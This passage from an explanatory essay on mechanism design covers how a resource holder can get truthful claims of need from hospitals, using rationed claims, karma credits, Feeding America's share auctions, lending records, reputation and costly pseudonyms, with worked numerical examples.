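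In the generator case, suppose the holder always finds out about a lie, but so late that it can take back only 60 percent of the generator's value. A hospital with low need that gets the generator by lying keeps the other 40 percent. It will tell the truth only if honesty gets it the generator at least 40 percent as often as a claim of high need would. If the holder always gives the generator to hospitals with high need, and gives it to those with low need 40 percent of the time, the average gain is 1.2 − 0.7 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.64, even though every claim is true and the checks are free.

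## Rationing claims and keeping records in repeated dealings

Audits and fines deal with one claim at a time. When the same hospitals negotiate repeatedly, the holder can instead limit how often the claimant may claim high need. Each false claim then leaves the claimant with one fewer to make when the need is real. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that with enough similar decisions, such limits make the losses from private information negligible.

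### Three marks for ten requests

Suppose the second hospital runs ten clinics and requests a spare generator for each at once. Each request repeats the original problem, with a probability of 0.3 that the need is 9 rather than 3. The claimant may mark three requests as urgent, and the holder grants only those.

The claimant uses all three marks, since even a clinic with low need gains 3 from a generator. Moving a mark from a clinic with a need of 9 to one with a need of 3 would cost it 6, so it marks its real needs first. As when it ranks its needs in words, it can exaggerate one need only by understating another. But the number of real needs varies, and only 27 percent of the time is it exactly three. The average gain follows in four steps:

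1. The probabilities of zero, one and two real needs are 0.028, 0.121 and 0.233. The average number of marks wasted on low needs is therefore 3 × 0.028 + 2 × 0.121 + 1 × 0.233 = 0.56.
2. There are three real needs on average, the same as the number of marks, so an average of 0.56 real needs go unmarked.
3. The other 2.44 marks go to real needs and gain 4 each, or 9.76. The wasted marks lose 2 each, or 1.12.
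4. The total gain is 8.64 for ten requests, or 0.86 per request, compared with an ideal of 1.2.

The holder has good reason to grant marked requests, because 81 percent of them reflect a real need, far more than the 1/3 it requires. A fourth mark would raise the average gain slightly, to 0.87, because it would mark a real need 35 percent of the time.

The loss per request shrinks as the number of requests grows, because unusually high and low numbers of needs partly cancel out.

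| Requests | Marks | Real needs left unmarked | Average gain per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.82 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 5.78 | 1.17 |

When the number of requests grows a hundredfold, the number of real needs left unmarked grows only about tenfold. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that, in general, the share of decisions on which a participant has to lie falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions.

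When requests arrive one at a time, the average gain is again 0.86 if the claimant marks real needs as they occur and uses any leftover marks on the last few requests. But a claimant that cares little about later requests will use its marks on the first low needs that arise, so the result for decisions over time holds only if participants are patient.

The method also gets around Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result for sales. In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, a seller's value is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and a buyer's is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, all equally likely. Over many separate sales, each side must report each of its five values exactly a fifth of the time. They trade at the midpoint of the two reports whenever the buyer's is higher. A buyer can't always claim a low value, because it has to report 1 as often as 0.2.

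A seller whose values all happened to be high would lose by taking part, so Jackson and Sonnenschein let either side withdraw, but only from all the sales at once. Someone who could withdraw from individual sales might lie and then cancel the ones that turned out badly.

With more than two types, participants may lie more often than the ration forces them to. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, give an example in which a participant must request A, B and C once each but needs A, A and B, in that order. Requesting A, C and B takes one lie. But if getting C when it needs A would be disastrous, the participant will request A, B and C instead, which takes two. They loosened a bound in the original theorem for this reason, but the share of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

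### Bidding with credits

A fixed number of marks has to match how often needs arise, so someone has to know that frequency. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) studied a more flexible ration in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*. Agents bid credits called karma for a resource and earn credits by giving way, but they can't buy them with money.

One round could go as follows, with numbers that Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, use for cars at an intersection:

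1. Two hospitals, drawn at random from many, want the same generator tonight. Each has 9 credits.
2. Each submits a sealed bid in whole credits, up to its balance. The hospital whose backup has failed bids 6, and the other bids 2.
3. The higher bidder gets the generator. A coin toss would settle a tie.
4. The winner pays its 6 credits into a common pool, and the loser pays nothing.
5. The system divides the pool equally among all hospitals. If the winning bid was 6 in every encounter that night, each hospital gets 3 credits. The winner then has 6 and the loser 12.

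How much an agent should bid depends on what credits will be worth to it later, which depends on how everyone else bids. Elokda and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists in which the distribution of credit balances stays constant, and computed it for a case in which an agent usually loses 1 when it fails to get the resource, but occasionally loses 10. In that equilibrium, agents bid sparingly, but bid more when the matter is urgent. When they have few credits and expect an emergency soon, they bid nothing, so agents tend to have more credits by the time an emergency comes.

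The researchers compared this with a planner who sees every agent's urgency and always serves the more urgent one. In simulations with 200 agents and 1,000 encounters per agent, karma came close to the planner's efficiency when agents gave enough weight to the future. It also spread access more evenly. The equilibrium achieves more than 99 percent of the possible efficiency for the simpler patterns of urgency in the 2024 paper.

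Agents that ignore the future bid everything they have. If winners also pay losers directly instead of through a pool, all the credits end up with one agent at a time, and coin tosses decide nearly everything else. When only half of the agents are patient, the patient ones build up larger balances and get the resource somewhat more often. A small tax proportional to the square of the balance, 0.5 credits on a balance of 10 and 2 on a balance of 20, removed most of this advantage.

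### People bidding karma

For the 2024 experiment, Elokda and colleagues recruited 400 people online and put them in 20 groups of 20. Each group played 50 rounds in random pairs. Everyone started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. Winning was worth 1 point in an ordinary round and more in an urgent one. Players in half of the groups could bid any amount, while those in the other half could bid either nothing or half their balance.

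The table shows the average improvement over a random allocation and what it would have been if the more urgent player had always won.

| Urgent rounds | Bids allowed | Average improvement | Greatest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, worth 5 points | Nothing or half | 5.1% | 33% |
| Half, worth 5 points | Any amount | 5.4% | 33% |
| A quarter, worth 9 points | Nothing or half | 10.7% | 50% |
| A quarter, worth 9 points | Any amount | 8.3% | 50% |

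Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than random allocation, but they achieved at most about a fifth of the possible improvement. When the researchers ranked players by their results, every 10% band except the lowest did better than the corresponding band under random allocation, and the lowest consisted largely of people who had stopped playing.

The most common mistake was bidding too much when little was at stake. Players whose bids were, on average, within about one credit of the equilibrium achieved almost the full improvement. An AI agent could avoid this mistake by computing its bids with the algorithm in the 2022 paper, but the experiment did not include AI agents.

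A fixed ration may be easier for people to use. Elokda and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Engelmann and Grimm in which players had 20 tokens for 40 rounds, knew that on average half of the rounds would be urgent, and achieved near-optimal results. In simulations, even a ration with half or twice the right number of tokens achieved roughly half of the possible improvement, more than people achieved with karma. But the simulated players told the truth as far as the ration allowed, while the people in the karma experiment made mistakes.

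### How food banks bid for donations

Feeding America, the largest hunger charity in the United States, has used a similar system since 2005. According to KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025), the charity used to rank its food banks by need and call the one at the top of the list whenever a shipment came in, whether or not that food bank wanted it.

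The old system was meant to give each food bank the same weight of food per needy client. But according to the blog Market Design, the food allocated this way was only about a tenth of what food banks distributed, and the charity knew little about the rest. A food bank with a warehouse full of potatoes could therefore look as needy as one with an empty warehouse.

Food banks now bid for truckloads of food in a currency called shares. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auctions take place twice a day and that the network has more than 200 food banks. Bids are sealed, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. Each night, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among the food banks, using a formula that reflects their need. Conversable Economist's *How Food Banks Use Markets* (2017) adds that a food bank with enough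 unspent shares gets no more, on the reasoning that it evidently doesn't need them.

The bids revealed differences that the old formula had missed. The American Economic Association notes that a food bank could get seven pounds of cheaper food, such as snacks, for the price of one pound of costlier food, such as cereal or meat. Food banks could therefore choose between quantity and quality depending on what they already had. Prendergast found in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that their choices differed enormously from their old allocations, and that the supply of food rose by roughly 100 million pounds around the time the system began.

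The economist Samuel Altmann estimated that the change was worth as much to the food banks as 17.1 percent more food. The estimate depends on a model of how the food banks bid, because he inferred their needs from their bids rather than observing them directly.

### Truthful rules for shared pools

In some pools, every member contributes resources and borrows when it needs more. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) shows how a rule can make everyone report honestly and still treat a member badly. Suppose three hospitals each contribute one generator a day for three days. Hospitals A and B want two generators every day. Hospital C wants none on the first two days and six on the third.

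A standard rule divides each day's generators as evenly as possible among the hospitals that want them, ignoring earlier days. No hospital can gain by lying, but A and B end up with four generator-days each and C with one. Zahedi and Freeman propose LendRecoup, a rule that records what each member has lent. By the third day, C has lent two generators and A and B have borrowed one each, so C gets all three, and every hospital ends up with three generator-days.

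This record reintroduces a reason to lie, because what a hospital reports today affects what it can reclaim later. Zahedi and Freeman proved that no rule that treats members alike can guarantee honest reports while also avoiding waste and repaying lenders in this way. LendRecoup gives up part of the honesty guarantee. A member can't gain today by misreporting today's demand, but may gain on later days.

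When claimants don't want more than they need, a simple cap can keep them honest even in a single encounter. In *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026) study a planner who serves claimants in turn and can't check their demands. Suppose the holder lends each hospital the hours it requests, up to six, and unneeded hours waste a hospital's fuel and staff time. A hospital that needs four hours will request four, and one that needs nine can't get more than six by exaggerating.

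In the two-claimant case, they proved that a cap is the best truthful rule for serving the first claimant if getting too much does that claimant little harm. If it does a lot of harm, the planner may do better by offering only certain amounts, such as two hours or six. In their simulations, the planner could lose far more by ignoring the possibility of lies than by using only truthful rules.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the charity GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and relied on what health facilities said they needed. A U.S. government watchdog reported concerns that states may have requested more supplies than they needed. A cap on requests would remove the reason to inflate them, but it would treat a hospital that needs slightly more than the cap like one that needs ten times as much.

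### Needs that don't fit the ration

A claimant whose needs are more frequent than the holder thinks will run out of marks. Suppose 60 percent of the clinics' needs are real instead of 30 percent. With three marks for ten requests, about half of the real needs go unmarked, and the average gain is 1.19 instead of the ideal 2.4. If the holder knew the true frequency, it would do better to grant every request whatever the claim, for an average gain of 1.6.

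Karma also underserves agents who have urgent needs more often. Elokda and colleagues simulated a population in which a tenth of the agents had an urgent need 50 percent of the time and the rest had one 10 percent of the time. A planner who could see urgency gave the resource to the needier agents in 68 percent of their encounters. Under karma, they got it in only 43.6 percent, less often than the other agents, because they had to spread their credits over more emergencies.

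Rationing therefore shows when a claimant needs something most, but not which claimant needs it most. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's words, the holder can ask, "Which decision do you care more about?" A hospital whose needs are always 3 or 4 will also use its three marks, putting them on its needs of 4. If the holder mistakes these for needs of 9, it gives away generators that are worth 5 to its own hospital.

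Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, regard this equal treatment as a strength when nobody can compare urgency between users. They show that in many settings karma equilibria maximise the product of users' long-run benefits, which, like the Nash solution, requires no such comparison. Two commuters competing for a fast lane may accept this idea of fairness, but it is harder to defend when one hospital needs power for patients on ventilators and the other wants to light its car park.

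Needs may also come in clusters, though Jackson and Sonnenschein assume they arise independently. Suppose a storm knocks out all ten clinics' backups with probability 0.3, and otherwise all the backups work. After a storm, the three marks meet three of the ten needs, and the hospitals gain 12. Without a storm, the claimant wastes all three marks, and the hospitals lose 6. The average gain per request is (0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 6) / 10 = −0.06, so the holder would do better to ignore the marks.

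The claimant could save its marks for storms. If it had 30 marks for ten years with ten requests each, and storms came independently from year to year, it could mark every request in three storm years. The average gain would return to 0.86. But the holder would need ten spare generators in a single year, and the claimant would have to be patient. Limits on saving, such as the food banks' ceiling on shares, would also make this harder. If the same storm hits every hospital, they will all use their marks at the same time, and the holder can't tell which to help first.

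One way to handle unequal needs is to give needier claimants a larger allowance. Feeding America allocates shares by the number of needy clients. A committee can also consider requests for extra shares because of hardship that the formula doesn't measure, according to Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor*. These requests are again claims of need, and the committee needs evidence to judge them.

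Checking this evidence can still cost less than checking proof of every need. If checking the second hospital's outage records costs 5 and settles its allowance for the next 100 requests, the check costs 0.05 per request. But the holder should not base the allowance on the number of past claims, because a hospital would then make unnecessary claims to increase it. The allowance must also apply to the hospital rather than to each of its agents, because a hospital that can register under two names would otherwise get two allowances.

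### When a reputation is worth keeping

If the holder eventually discovers false claims, it can keep a record of them instead of rationing claims. Suppose the hospitals face the original problem repeatedly, with one generator each time. The holder believes every claim until it discovers a lie, and from then on it ignores that claimant's claims.

An honest claimant gets a benefit of 9 in three encounters out of ten, or 2.7 on average. A lie gains 3 at once but forfeits this benefit in every later encounter. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that the claimant gives to the next encounter relative to the present one. It is lower if the hospitals may stop dealing with each other. All future encounters together are then worth 2.7δ/(1 − δ), and lying doesn't pay if

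3 ≤ 2.7δ/(1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 3/5.7, or about 0.53. The hospitals then achieve the full average gain of 1.2 without needing proof, signals or audits, as long as the truth comes out before the next encounter.

Late discovery weakens the threat. If a lie is discovered only just before the tenth encounter after it, the claimant can keep lying in the meantime, and δ must be at least 0.92 to deter lying. δ must be about as high if one lie in ten is discovered promptly and the rest never are. A holder may well learn later that a backup generator was working all along, but it will rarely learn how much patients would have suffered without the spare, so reputation gives little protection against exaggerated accounts of hardship.

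If an honest agent makes a mistake, such as misreading its own records, permanent distrust also makes the hospitals lose 1.2 in every later encounter. A temporary penalty can be enough to deter lying. If δ is 0.95 and the holder discovers lies at once, a liar whose claims are ignored in the next two encounters loses 2.7 × (0.95 + 0.90) = 5.0, more than the 3 it gained.

### Agents that can change their names

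A record of lies does not deter someone who can start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, retell a newspaper report about a woman who won sympathy in an online support group by inventing an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. After the group found out, she joined others with new stories, the last known being that she was dying of AIDS. In another case, a girl spent months deceiving a group for parents of premature babies. Its members then agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

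Friedman and Resnick's model explains why such suspicion is hard to avoid. In each round, players play a Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players.

If names are permanent and everyone can see past behavior, players can cooperate with everyone except those who recently broke the rules. A player who always cheats gets 2 once and nothing afterward, while a cooperative player, who leaves after each round with probability α, gets 1 per round for an average of 1/α rounds. Cooperation is therefore stable if α is at most 1/2. The probability of staying, 1 − α, acts as the discount factor.

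If players can easily change names, a cheat can come back as a newcomer, so deterring cheating requires making that return unattractive enough. Established players can do this by treating newcomers badly. Players could instead threaten that everyone will cheat forever after a single offence, but then one mistake or one malicious player would destroy all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that when a small share of players are malicious or make mistakes, no equilibrium allows substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers are treated badly.

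In the hospitals' case, the holder would have to ignore any claims a newcomer makes in its first two encounters, the same penalty a known liar gets. The hospitals would then lose 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 in gains each time an honest newcomer arrived. A new hospital whose backup failed in its first week would get no help, because the holder couldn't tell it from a liar with a new name. The problem is worse with AI agents because they are easy to replace.

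An entry fee would let the holder trust newcomers at once. At a δ of 0.95, a fee of about 3.2 would cancel the gain from lying and then changing names. But as Friedman and Resnick point out, fees exclude people who would benefit only a little from taking part.

They prefer an identifier that each participant can get only once for a given setting. An issuer checks who the participant is and uses encryption to keep the identifier from revealing this to others. Every agent working for the second hospital would use the same identifier, so a new agent would inherit the old one's record. The holder could trust a new hospital from its first request, provided the issuer can recognise a hospital that applies again through a subsidiary.
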